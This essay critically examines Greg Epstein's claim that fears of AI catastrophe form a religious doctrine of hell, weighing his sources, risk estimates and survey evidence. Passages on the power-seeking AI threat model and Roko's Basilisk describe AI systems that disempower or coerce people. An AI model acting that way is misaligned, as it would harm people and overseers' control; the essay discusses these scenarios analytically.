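# Greg M. Epstein on AI Doom as Apocalyptic Religion

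## In what sense does Epstein call technology a religion?

Greg M. Epstein argues in *Tech Agnostic* (2024) that technology has become the world's most powerful religion. In his account, warnings that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity are that religion's teaching about hell and the end of the world. The strength of this claim depends on what he means by "religion", a word he uses more strictly in some places than in others.

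### The author and his book

Epstein has worked around religion for most of his adult life without believing in any god. He spent five years training as a secular humanist rabbi, as he recounts in *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?* (2024). In 2005 he became the humanist chaplain at Harvard, where he advises nonreligious students on ethical and existential questions, and he has held the same post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 2018. His first book, *Good Without God*, was a bestseller, and for about a decade he ran a congregation for atheists and agnostics. According to the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet, he was the first "ethicist in residence" at the technology news site TechCrunch.

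The invitation from MIT prompted the idea for *Tech Agnostic*. A year earlier, Facebook had revised its mission statement to promise to help people build community, and Epstein noticed that he had always described the purpose of a congregation in roughly the same way. He calls himself a "professional atheist" about traditional gods and an agnostic about Tech, because some technologies may well deserve trust and he often cannot tell which.

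Epstein uses "Tech" to mean the culture, companies and beliefs of Silicon Valley. He has no quarrel with technology in general, which is as old as the human species. Tech is a recent offshoot, and he notes that the word came into wide use only in the 1980s, along with personal computers. He also treats AI and Tech as interchangeable in the book. This is convenient, but it places anyone scrolling through a phone in the same faith as people who predict human extinction.

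Epstein divides the book into three parts. Part I, on beliefs, contains chapter 1, "Tech Theology", and chapter 2, "Doctrine". Part II, on practices, covers hierarchies and castes (chapter 3), ritual (chapter 4) and "Apocalypse(s)" (chapter 5). Part III is about critics and reformers, whom he calls apostates, heretics and humanists. Chapters 1, 2 and 5 bear on AI catastrophe. In the introduction, he lists heaven and hell among the beliefs and "avoiding or bringing about a technological apocalypse" among the practices, so Tech's followers act on the end of the world as well as believe in it.

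### What counts as a religion

Epstein's working definition of religion is broad. It covers the mix of institutions, rituals, identities, values and beliefs that people use to bind themselves together and find meaning in a world that might seem to have none, and it doesn't require a god or anything supernatural. He has argued for years, against atheists such as Richard Dawkins and Sam Harris, that many devout people treat dogma as an afterthought. He also cites the Catholic theologian John Haught, who defines religions as the ways people seek reassurance in the face of fate, death and guilt, especially through the sense that a larger dimension of reality has taken hold of them. Epstein remarks that the internet also carries people off into a seemingly infinite dimension. This comparison is rather hasty, because Haught's believers take that larger reality to be ultimate, and few people think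 of the internet that way.

He also openly chooses to measure Tech against Christianity. He argues that Christians made the modern concept of religion and then judged other traditions by it. He keeps their sense of the word because he wants readers to notice how much power it gave Christians. He does not dwell on the drawback, which is that anyone who searches Silicon Valley for the parts of Christianity will look for a heaven, a hell and a last day, and will probably find something that fits each.

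In the book's introduction, Epstein asks himself whether he means the comparison literally or as a metaphor, and jokingly answers "Yes." His claims range from the literal to the metaphorical. At the literal end, some people do worship machines, or say they do. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, a passage adapted from the book, describes Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of an AI godhead. It also introduces Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon Transhumanist who equates the resurrection of the dead with the singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and transforms life.

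Yet Epstein told Justin Hendrix, in the interview *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse* (2024), that he was not calling the whole of Silicon Valley a religion in Levandowski's sense. He asked listeners to try the comparison and see what they learned from it. The introduction gives the most defensible version of the argument, which is that the comparison is imperfect but nobody has a better concept for what technology now does to people's lives. On this reading, the thesis proposes a way to describe technology, and its merit depends on whether "religion" captures anything that "industry" or "ideology" would miss.

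Epstein distinguishes a religion's theology from its doctrines. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), he described theology as the grand narrative and doctrines as specific beliefs, such as a heaven, a hell or a triune God. (The book's introduction defines theology a little differently, as "a set of moral messages".) In Christianity, the story of fall and redemption would be theology. Tech's grand story seems to be one of unlimited growth. Its symbols, he said in the same interview, are the invisible hand of the market and the hockey-stick graph, on which a line runs flat and then shoots upward. A forecast of AI catastrophe is then a doctrine. It gives the story a terrible ending but also presupposes it, since only a technology whose powers keep multiplying could end the human race.

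Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Several overlapping groups take that risk from AI seriously. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists are drawn to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which makes extinction look far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive would be alone. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, an internet forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive name for anyone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely, whichever group they belong to.

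### Earlier writers on technology as religion

Epstein says that others had the idea before him. One was the critic Neil Postman, who in *Technopoly* (1992) used the title word for a culture given over to the "deification of technology", whose members look to technology for authority, satisfaction and orders. Epstein presents him as arguing that Americans had largely replaced religion with faith in technology, which is accurate but incomplete. Postman valued religion as a story about where people come from and where they are headed, and he wrote that technopoly functioned "without a transcendent narrative to provide moral underpinnings". Epstein in effect disagrees, because he thinks Tech does have a transcendent narrative, and he is worried by it.

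The historian David Noble's view differs from Epstein's more than the introduction suggests. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), Noble argued that technology and religion grew up together in the West and that engineers inherited religious hopes. He began with medieval monasteries, where monks came to see the mechanical arts as a way to recover Adam's lost perfection, and traced that hope to the space program and AI research. In a passage that George Scialabba quotes in his review *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Noble says he is not claiming that technology has become a new secular religion "with its own clerical caste, arcane rituals, and articles of faith". Epstein defends that claim almost item by item, with chapters on castes, ritual and doctrine, and his summary of Noble omits the disclaimer. A historian can test Noble's thesis against what inventors wrote and believed,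 while Epstein's rests much more on resemblances between technology and religion.

The theologians Harvey Cox and Anne Foerst came close to Epstein's reading of AI in a 1997 paper that he quotes. Marvin Minsky, founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had predicted a computerized form of life as far above humans as humans are above "lifeless chemistry". Cox and Foerst replied that such language belongs to eschatology, the religious teaching about the end of the world, judgment, heaven and hell. Foerst told Epstein in 2022 that she did not dispute his calling Tech a religion, but that she found it an unsatisfying one.

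Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whom Epstein leaves out of the introduction's history of the idea, had worked out the parallel in more detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, which were alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies that can live there. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In these books, people are alienated by having bodies that learn slowly, forget and die. The new world is cyberspace, which believers enter by copying their minds into machines, and evolution rather than God guarantees the outcome.

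*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) adds a comparison with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas shaped a different reception for robots and Shinto priests sometimes performed rites when factories installed them. This supports Epstein's sense that inherited Christian ideas influence how Westerners talk about AI. Geraci's method is also stricter than applying a broad definition of religion, because he names the features that make a text apocalyptic, and a given text may lack them.

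Most of this literature is about a heaven. The books Geraci studied present the passage to machine life as both inevitable and good. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, a blog post that draws on Noble, ends by observing that the religion of technology appears to have no doctrine of final judgment. By the time Epstein wrote, a movement with billionaire donors was warning that AI might kill everyone, so he could supply that doctrine by treating the warning as the religion's version of hell. Syed Mustafa Ali's *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* had already brought existential risk into the discussion, in a critique of Geraci that centered on race. Epstein is more distinctive in extending the congregation to anyone with a smartphone and in concluding that Tech needs a reformation from within.

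### Football, sneakers and capitalism

Epstein acknowledges that many things count as religions under so broad a definition. When he asked people for analogies to religion, they suggested the Grateful Dead, veganism, elk hunting and South Indian cinema. He allows that someone might make a valid case for the University of Texas football team or limited-edition Nike sneakers. But he argues that these would be minor or middling cults, because they affect few people or only a narrow part of life, whereas Tech has billions of customers who use its products almost every minute of the day.

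Tech's scale could make it the most powerful religion, but only if something other than scale makes it a religion in the first place. Electricity is also used at every hour of the day, and nobody takes that as a sign of faith. By Epstein's own definition, what makes something a religion is that it binds people together and gives them meaning.

The hosts at the Center for Humane Technology pressed him on roughly this point. Aza Raskin thought that checking a phone was a compulsion rather than a ritual, and Daniel Barcay said that it left him far from contemplative. Epstein replied that people often pray and scroll for the same reason, to dissociate from stress. That may be true of some prayer, but the fact that both offer escape is weak evidence that both provide meaning. Raskin's own suggestion seems better. He suggested that when people let a feed shape how they understand the world, they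 are using it for something religion used to do.

Even granting that, the fact that technology has billions of users lends little support to the part of the analogy about AI doom, because a person can check a phone hundreds of times a day without holding any view about existential risk.

Capitalism is a harder case than football. Epstein conducted nearly two hundred interviews for the book and often heard the complaint that capitalism is the real religion and Tech merely a part of it. He promises a full discussion in chapter 1, and for now answers that technology came first, since aqueducts and spears are older than any capitalist economy. This answer fails on his own terms, because his subject is Tech, which is plainly younger than capitalism.

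In interviews he argues instead that "tech ate capitalism", so that no form of capitalism is left outside it. He similarly told Hendrix that the word "industry" no longer fits tech, because every industry of any consequence is now a tech industry. But if tech and capitalism have merged, one could just as well say that capitalism has taken the form of Tech. And a Tech that extends to every industry is too wide to be a community of belief. The religion label is more useful for explaining beliefs that the profit motive explains poorly. Wanting a return on an investment doesn't give anyone a reason to expect the resurrection of the dead, and it at best partly explains why people outside the companies fear for the survival of the species.

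Preston Gralla, in a review for the online magazine The Arts Fuse, accepts most of Epstein's description of tech but objects to calling it a religion. He writes that tech is "a hard-nosed business" and that only strict regulation and hard-charging prosecutors can rein it in. He finds Epstein's remedies toothless, including the advice to flatten company hierarchies, which Epstein gives without explaining how to do it. In a later comment under the review, Gralla repeated that people do treat technology in ways they have traditionally treated religions. He therefore disagrees mainly with Epstein's remedies, and he has a point, because moral appeals to a company can't replace a law.

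The choice between religion and business is less sharp than he makes it, though. Gralla likens Epstein's advice to the Catholics of the 1960s who hoped to reform their church by playing guitars at mass, while the church went on shielding abusive priests from prosecution. That church is a religion by any definition, and it still needed prosecutors, so calling Tech a religion would not stop regulators from acting either.

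## How does he turn AI catastrophe into a doctrine of hell and apocalypse?

Epstein matches predictions about AI to parts of Christian belief: heaven, hell, a god, punishment for unbelievers, and prophets. Some of these matches are much stronger than others, and the match between extinction and hell, which matters most for AI risk, is among the weaker ones.

### Heaven in the cloud

The clearest version of heaven comes from Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload their minds into computers and escape death. He takes hundreds of pills a day, hoping to live until then. Kurzweil also says the singularity will give life meaning. Epstein told Hendrix that he had asked Kurzweil whether life had lacked meaning until now, and that Kurzweil allowed it may have been "somewhat meaningful". Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believes that a Google chatbot is sentient, told Epstein that Kurzweil designed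 Google's Gemini model to resurrect his dead father. That claim is secondhand, but Daniel Barcay of the Center for Humane Technology also recalled Kurzweil talking for years about bringing his father back through his writings. Kurzweil's predictions include immortality, resurrection and a meaning for life, so the comparison with heaven seems fair.

Epstein adds that Kurzweil's paradise always lies 10 or 20 years away, too far off for anyone to check. This criticism is less fair, because Kurzweil has made a forecast that anyone can check quite soon. In the Super Data Science podcast episode *Tech is Our New Religion And It Needs Reformation* (2024), the host Jon Krohn mentioned that Kurzweil predicts artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, before 2029.

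For Epstein, the longtermist future is a larger heaven, with more people in it. *The Weird Worship of Tech That Demands Serious Questioning*, his digest of the book, cites a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the trillions of digital lives that advanced technology could make possible. Bostrom counted their absence as a loss caused by delay. Epstein concludes that, on this view, anyone who withholds money from AI companies might be committing genocide, though the word "genocide" is Epstein's. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closer to making that accusation when he calls deaths that a faster AI program would have prevented "a form of murder". Epstein worries that rulers can use the promise of any heaven to justify almost anything. They can tell people whose lives are miserable to stop complaining and obey, because paradise is coming.

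Epstein, who trained in divinity, sometimes reads theology into ordinary hopes about technology. Krohn told him that AI might exceed human understanding, and that he hoped this would be good for most people and maybe for everyone. Epstein replied that this sounded like a slow rapture, the event in which some Protestants believe God will lift the faithful to heaven. In his version, the deserving rise and the others, perhaps people of the wrong race or gender, do not. Krohn had said nothing about who deserved what, and Epstein admitted that he was paraphrasing "very loosely".

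### Hell, and a god to send people there

In the book's introduction, Epstein reports that effective altruists and their billionaire donors see at least a 10 percent risk of AI killing every human being within a century, then adds, "See under: Tech Hell."

Of Epstein's two words for human extinction, "apocalypse" fits better than "hell". In most Christian teaching, hell is for the wicked or the unbelieving, and the saved escape it. Extinction would kill everybody, including the people who had warned about it, and no one could avoid it by holding the right beliefs. The difference matters because much of the force of a preacher's warning about hell comes from offering each listener a personal way to escape it.

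Epstein finds the most literal version of tech's god in Way of the Future, Anthony Levandowski's church. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human" would effectively be a god, though not one that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving it with a "couple thousand people". Epstein describes this god as jealous and says it will be angry with anyone slow to worship. But the anger appears only in Epstein's paraphrase. In the statements quoted in the adapted passage, Levandowski speaks of a being that might "help us and guide us".

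Epstein's example of a god who punishes is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on the forum LessWrong. It supposes that people will one day build a superintelligent AI whose goal is to do as much good as possible. Every day without this AI, people die whom it could have saved, so it would prefer to have existed sooner. It can't send orders back in time, but people living now can reason about how it will behave. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and failed to help build it, some of them will help out of fear. The AI therefore has to be one that really would carry out the punishment, by torturing those who didn't help, or simulated copies of them if they have died. Anyone who never heard the argument is safe, because a threat can't influence people who don't know about it. The thought experiment is named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile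 that could kill with a glance, because hearing the argument puts a person in danger.

The punishment is the weakest step in the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing people cannot make it exist any earlier, so a machine devoted to doing good would seem to have good reason not to torture anyone. The argument has to assume that the AI will carry out a threat it never made, merely because people in the past could have predicted it.

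Epstein calls this "AI hell", and here the comparison works much better than it does for extinction. The punishment is individual, it falls on those who knew and did not act, and devotion averts it. He goes too far when he adds that the story includes a need to convert every nonbeliever on earth. A believer who spread the word would be exposing friends to torture. Eliezer Yudkowsky banned the topic from LessWrong, saying that it had psychologically damaged some readers, which is hardly how missionaries treat their message. (How many people there took the story seriously is a separate matter.)

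Someone who feared the Basilisk would also act differently from someone who fears extinction, building superintelligence as fast as possible instead of wanting to slow down or stop. In Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology*, Epstein says that companies seek trillions of dollars for data centers by telling people, in effect, to pay or be "condemned". That threat fits the Basilisk rather than the extinction warning, because people who want the data centers stopped aren't making it.

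### Prophets and the argument from motivation

Epstein thinks the tech world constantly promotes its leaders as prophets. He calls Yudkowsky "a kind of prophetic hero" to self-described rationalists. He told Krohn that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire now in prison, had been effective altruism's Jesus figure, with the unusual feature that this Jesus was also the movement's biggest funder. The philosopher William MacAskill was his Paul. This is partly a joke, but it leads to a serious question that Epstein put in the interview with Hendrix, which is what use a warning of extinction has for the people who issue it. His answer amounts to a short argument:

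1. Threats of hell motivate people to follow whoever offers a way to avoid it.
2. A 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity is a threat of this kind.
3. Those who issue the threat present themselves as the only ones who can avert it.
4. Listeners should therefore be as wary of them as they would be of a preacher.

If someone says that humanity is on a precipice and that only they can help, Epstein asked, "why shouldn't I follow them wherever they want to lead me?"

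The evidence that extinction motivates people the way hell does is mixed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and policy organizations, argue that campaigns centered on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. People avoid thinking about death, they misjudge exponential growth, and the story doesn't connect to their own lives. Public concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships or mental health. This is roughly what one would expect of a hell that people could not escape individually.

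A few people do respond strongly to warnings of extinction by AI. The May 2026 Religion News Service article *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* opens with a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man who had been deeply afraid of extinction by AI. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. One case like this is weak evidence of how such warnings affect ordinary listeners. Epstein's premise probably holds for a small, committed minority, but he offers no evidence that it holds more widely.

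The weakest part of Epstein's argument is his claim that the people giving the warning present themselves as the only ones who can help. Yudkowsky responded to the attack by saying that "only law can prevent extinction". Asking legislatures to stop everyone from building superintelligence is hardly claiming to be the savior. The description fits companies better. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it insufficiently focused on safety, then set up a rival to build the same technology. A company that warns about a technology while raising money to build it more safely than its competitors does have an interest in being believed, as a preacher does. In the book's introduction, Epstein attributes the promise to Tech as a whole, "that it alone can save us because it alone can destroy us". That version is easier to defend than the one he aimed at effective altruists in the interview.

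Even if all the premises hold, they support only wariness, as Epstein grants. He told Hendrix that he can't know which tech prophecies will come true, and he told the Center for Humane Technology that Tech, unlike some religions he could name, has a "non-zero chance" of actually causing an apocalypse. These are large concessions, because evidence of danger deserves investigation whatever people think of those giving the warning. His argument addresses why people might believe a warning too readily. It doesn't settle whether the resemblance to religion makes the warning any less likely to be true.

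### Rival denominations

Doomers fear that AI will cause human extinction, while accelerationists think its existential risk is low and want it developed as fast as possible. In the same Religion News Service article, Epstein fits both groups into a single tech religion by pointing out that religions have always split. He compared their quarrel to skirmishes between "sects or denominations", each so confident in its view of AI that it thinks the view "justifies almost anything".

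The article is mainly about the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who goes further. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and Torres calls the group a secular religion. Torres thinks the two camps share an ultimate goal, a civilization spread across many galaxies, and disagree mostly about timing.

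Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that the camps don't agree on what AI is. Andreessen expects it to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal in a world without scarcity. Brennan calls that "an important disagreement". Denominations of one church usually accept the same scripture and dispute its meaning, but these groups disagree about the factual question of whether machines that powerful are coming at all. Brennan still concedes some resemblance, remarking that Lutherans hate other kinds of Lutherans most.

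### The apocalypse in Detroit

Epstein says chapter 5 is set in Detroit and describes an apocalypse that has already begun for some people. He spent two days there with Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher known online for comparing tech leaders to comic-book supervillains. Gilliard is so private that Epstein got the visit only by arranging a joint interview with Jim Starlin, Gilliard's favorite comic-book writer and artist. The chapter also features Thanos, the Marvel villain whose name comes from Thanatos, Freud's term for a death instinct.

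Detroit has thousands of surveillance cameras under a program that Epstein calls the Green Light Project. In his account, they let white suburbanites, whose families left after the uprisings of the 1960s, come in for shopping and sports without fear of crime, while nobody tries to improve the city for its residents. Epstein asked Gilliard whether Detroit was a preview of the surveillance others should expect. He recalls Gilliard telling him at the end of the visit that the tech apocalypse is already here and is "just unevenly distributed".

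The line adapts a well-known remark about the future, usually credited to the novelist William Gibson. It makes a fair point about whose disasters get called disasters, but it also changes the subject from extinction to surveillance and policing. Constant surveillance can ruin lives, but people can dismantle cameras and a city can recover from bad policing, while extinction leaves nobody to recover. If "apocalypse" covers both, the word no longer helps anyone decide how much effort each deserves.

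### Does talk of the far future distract from present harms?

Barcay asked whether the danger was that people were getting carried away by predictions about AI, or that the predictions might be right. Epstein said the real problem was instead that people are so fixed on a grand story about the long-term future that they neglect the present. For example, he said data centers near Mexico City were taking water that local farmers needed for crops and animals. In his digest of the book he goes further, claiming that the agenda behind beliefs like Tech Heaven is to crowd out "earthly concerns" such as carbon emissions and disinformation. He supports this claim about motive only by pointing out who benefits.

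Many others have said that existential risk is a distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that takes the risk seriously, describes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It also mentions a *Washington Post* piece quoting critics who think such claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and so draws attention away from current harms. Critics who make this argument have to show that hype and investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the rise made people neglect current harms. The second claim is doubtful, because ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear.

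The best direct evidence comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

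Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

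Unsurprisingly, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Across all groups in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

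In one contrary result from the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The larger third study found no such drop, so the result may well have been due to chance.

This counts against the claim Epstein made to Barcay, that people in general pay too little attention to the present because of stories about the future. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and treats the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

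Her caution is right, because five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants can also give every risk the top score, while a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next and a legislative committee has limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to study budgets, hearings and bills, and estimate what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

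The events of 2023 show how hard that would be. A defender can cite President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse. But the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park days later was mostly about catastrophic risks, and a critic can cite that.

Hoes and Gilardi also tested only whether warnings of catastrophe distract people. Epstein complains at least as much about promises of paradise, and told Barcay that AI distracts people with "future magic hope". A politician who expects AI to solve climate change has a reason to postpone cutting emissions, whereas one who expects AI to kill everyone might well want the data centers closed.

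The Detroit example doesn't support the distraction claim much either. Epstein attributes the cameras to suburban fear of crime and indifference to the city's residents, neither of which depends on beliefs about superintelligence.

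## How accurately does he report the AI risk thinkers he names?

Epstein bases his tech hell on the views of real people, so his comparison with religion depends on how accurately he reports those views. He gets the best-known estimate of the risk roughly right, but he attributes to Nick Bostrom nearly the opposite of what Bostrom concluded.

### The 10 percent

Epstein writes in the introduction that effective altruists and their donors see "no less than a 10 percent risk" of extinction. His note cites a list of the world's most pressing problems, as updated in May 2023, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists and others. Speaking to Hendrix, he described the figure as "a 10% chance" that runaway, unaligned AI will wipe out humanity this century, and he mentioned *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord.

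The figure probably comes from *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the profile of AI risk that 80,000 Hours published in 2022. Its author, Benjamin Hilton, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at "around 10%". He called this an overall guess based on other people's estimates. Some experts thought the risk was as low as 0.5 percent and others much higher than 50 percent, and Hilton said he was open to either being right. Ord also gives unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, out of a total of one in six from all causes. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 percent.

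Epstein gets the number and the century right, but he reports the estimate as the chance of extinction when it is the chance of existential catastrophe. That also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. On any view that takes those futures seriously, the chance of extinction alone must therefore be lower than 10 percent. By leaving them out, Epstein also misses a better religious parallel, since living indefinitely under machines that care nothing for people would be more like hell than being dead would.

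Read literally, "no less than" turns a very uncertain central guess into a minimum, which neither Hilton nor Ord supports. But Epstein may have meant it only as emphasis. In the same passage he counts the words "we believe" in Marc Andreessen's manifesto "no fewer than 113 times", and he dropped "no less than" when he spoke to Hendrix. Attributing the guess to a whole movement is harder to excuse, because Hilton wrote that the profile mainly represented his own views, though two senior colleagues broadly agreed with its conclusions.

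80,000 Hours has since stopped giving a number of its own. It replaced Hilton's profile in 2025 because, as its staff member Zershaaneh explained, the old one made a mostly theoretical case and there was now experimental evidence to discuss. In the new profile, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the organization says that it feels "very uncertain" and lists what others have estimated:

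| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of a 2021 report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.00002% to over 77% |
| Carlsmith himself | The same | 5%, later above 10% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 2023 | The same | 0.3%, then 1% after discussion |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% (median) |
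| AI experts, 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (average) |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | The same | 0.38% |

Of these estimates, only the two from the tournament are for extinction alone, and both are well below 10 percent. All the estimates are now several years old, and 80,000 Hours thinks progress in AI since then has probably raised the risk. It also argues that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would deserve serious attention, so its case does not depend on the figure Epstein quotes.

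The recent version of the list he cites gives no percentage. In it, 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" its ranking is wrong in some ways, encourages readers to work out their own, and points them to rival lists such as the United Nations' development goals. When he spoke to Hendrix, Epstein described the people giving the warning as thinking that only they can save anyone, but people who think that don't behave this way.

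80,000 Hours also addresses how far its fears depend on the longtermist future that Epstein treats as tech's heaven. It admits that it gives AI higher priority because it cares about future generations, but thinks that if AI could match people at most intellectual tasks as soon as 2030, the danger to people alive today would plausibly be enough to keep AI near the top of its list. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it added a profile on small groups using AI to seize power and placed it near the top. Epstein would presumably recognize that danger, since he worries about surveillance and about rulers exploiting other people's hopes.

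### Bostrom and the murder of digital beings

Epstein told Publishers Weekly that Bostrom foresees trillions of digital beings, but only if people do everything they can to create them immediately. Otherwise, Epstein said, "we are essentially murdering them."

Epstein is presumably drawing on Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which he cites in his digest of the book. The essay does begin with something like the view Epstein describes. Stars are burning up energy that a spacefaring civilization could use to support people, either biological or simulated on computers, so every delay in settling space prevents lives that would have been worth living. Bostrom conservatively estimates the loss at about a hundred trillion potential lives for each second of delay, so Epstein's "trillions" is, if anything, far too low.

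But Bostrom then compares the loss from delay with the loss from never colonizing space. If a civilization in space would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Raising the probability of colonizing space by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Bostrom arrives at the same figure and concludes that utilitarians should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its speed. By his calculation, slowing down for a century would be worthwhile if it made success even slightly more likely.

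The conclusion also applies only to utilitarians who count the happiness of possible people as fully as that of existing people. Bostrom notes that someone who cares only about people already alive would have a harder choice, because those people will die of old age while they wait for safer technology.

The word "murder" comes from Andreessen, and Epstein quoted him accurately when he spoke to the Center for Humane Technology. Andreessen was referring to ordinary people who die of preventable causes. In the same conversation, Aza Raskin described the idea as Silicon Valley's "invisible graveyard", filled by people who die because cancer drugs and self-driving cars come too late. Epstein seems to have combined Andreessen's accusation with Bostrom's digital beings. He may have been speaking loosely, and the book may put it better, but the mistake is serious because it makes Bostrom, who advocates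 caution, sound as if he favors haste.

Bostrom has since become more sympathetic to speed, for a different reason. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), he considers the question from the point of view of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of aging, if not of something else first. Under many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full. The argument leaves out future digital beings. Epstein could not have known about it in 2024, but it is a better target than the essay he chose for his worry about what a promised heaven can justify.

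### Yudkowsky and the Basilisk

In the passage adapted from the book, Epstein ranks Roko's Basilisk above Levandowski's church, in size or influence, among communities of people who fear an AI god. But the Basilisk never had a community of believers, as even Levandowski's small church did. It was an argument on a forum, and most people there who knew it thought it was wrong. Epstein also makes a minor error in dating Roko's post to 2011, since it appeared in July 2010.

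Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years, which made the idea famous. He explained on Reddit in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's argument correct. He was shocked that someone who believed he had discovered an idea that could get people tortured for thinking about it had promptly posted it on the public internet. Epstein quotes Yudkowsky's complaint about psychological damage to readers, which by itself could suggest that Yudkowsky feared the Basilisk himself. Yudkowsky's first response also gave that impression, because he called Roko an idiot and warned, in capital letters, against thinking in detail about whether a superintelligence might blackmail you.

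Some readers did take the argument seriously. In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, about 72 percent of those who answered the question thought the argument was incorrect and 5 percent thought it was correct. The other 23 percent accepted the argument but thought its conclusion didn't apply for other reasons. About 9 percent said they had felt anxious about it, and another 12 percent said they had, but only because they worried about everything. These figures are rough because respondents chose to take part, but they suggest that a minority were frightened for a while and very few believed the argument.

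Epstein anticipates the objection that people who discuss such scenarios may not be serious. He answers it by introducing Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon Transhumanist. Cannon is certainly sincere in his belief in a resurrection, but that isn't evidence of how many people fear the Basilisk.

The Basilisk also plays no part in 80,000 Hours' case for AI risk. 80,000 Hours worries that an AI system with goals nobody intended would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and would disempower people because they might get in its way. This argument doesn't depend on who helped to build the system, so someone who thinks Roko's argument is absurd has no reason to change their estimate of the danger.

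### Hinton the doomer

Epstein described Geoffrey Hinton to Hendrix as a "Nobel laureate doomer", a month after Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, and he gave the same range in August 2025. Earlier in 2024 he had said that he thought the risk was above 50 percent but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower.

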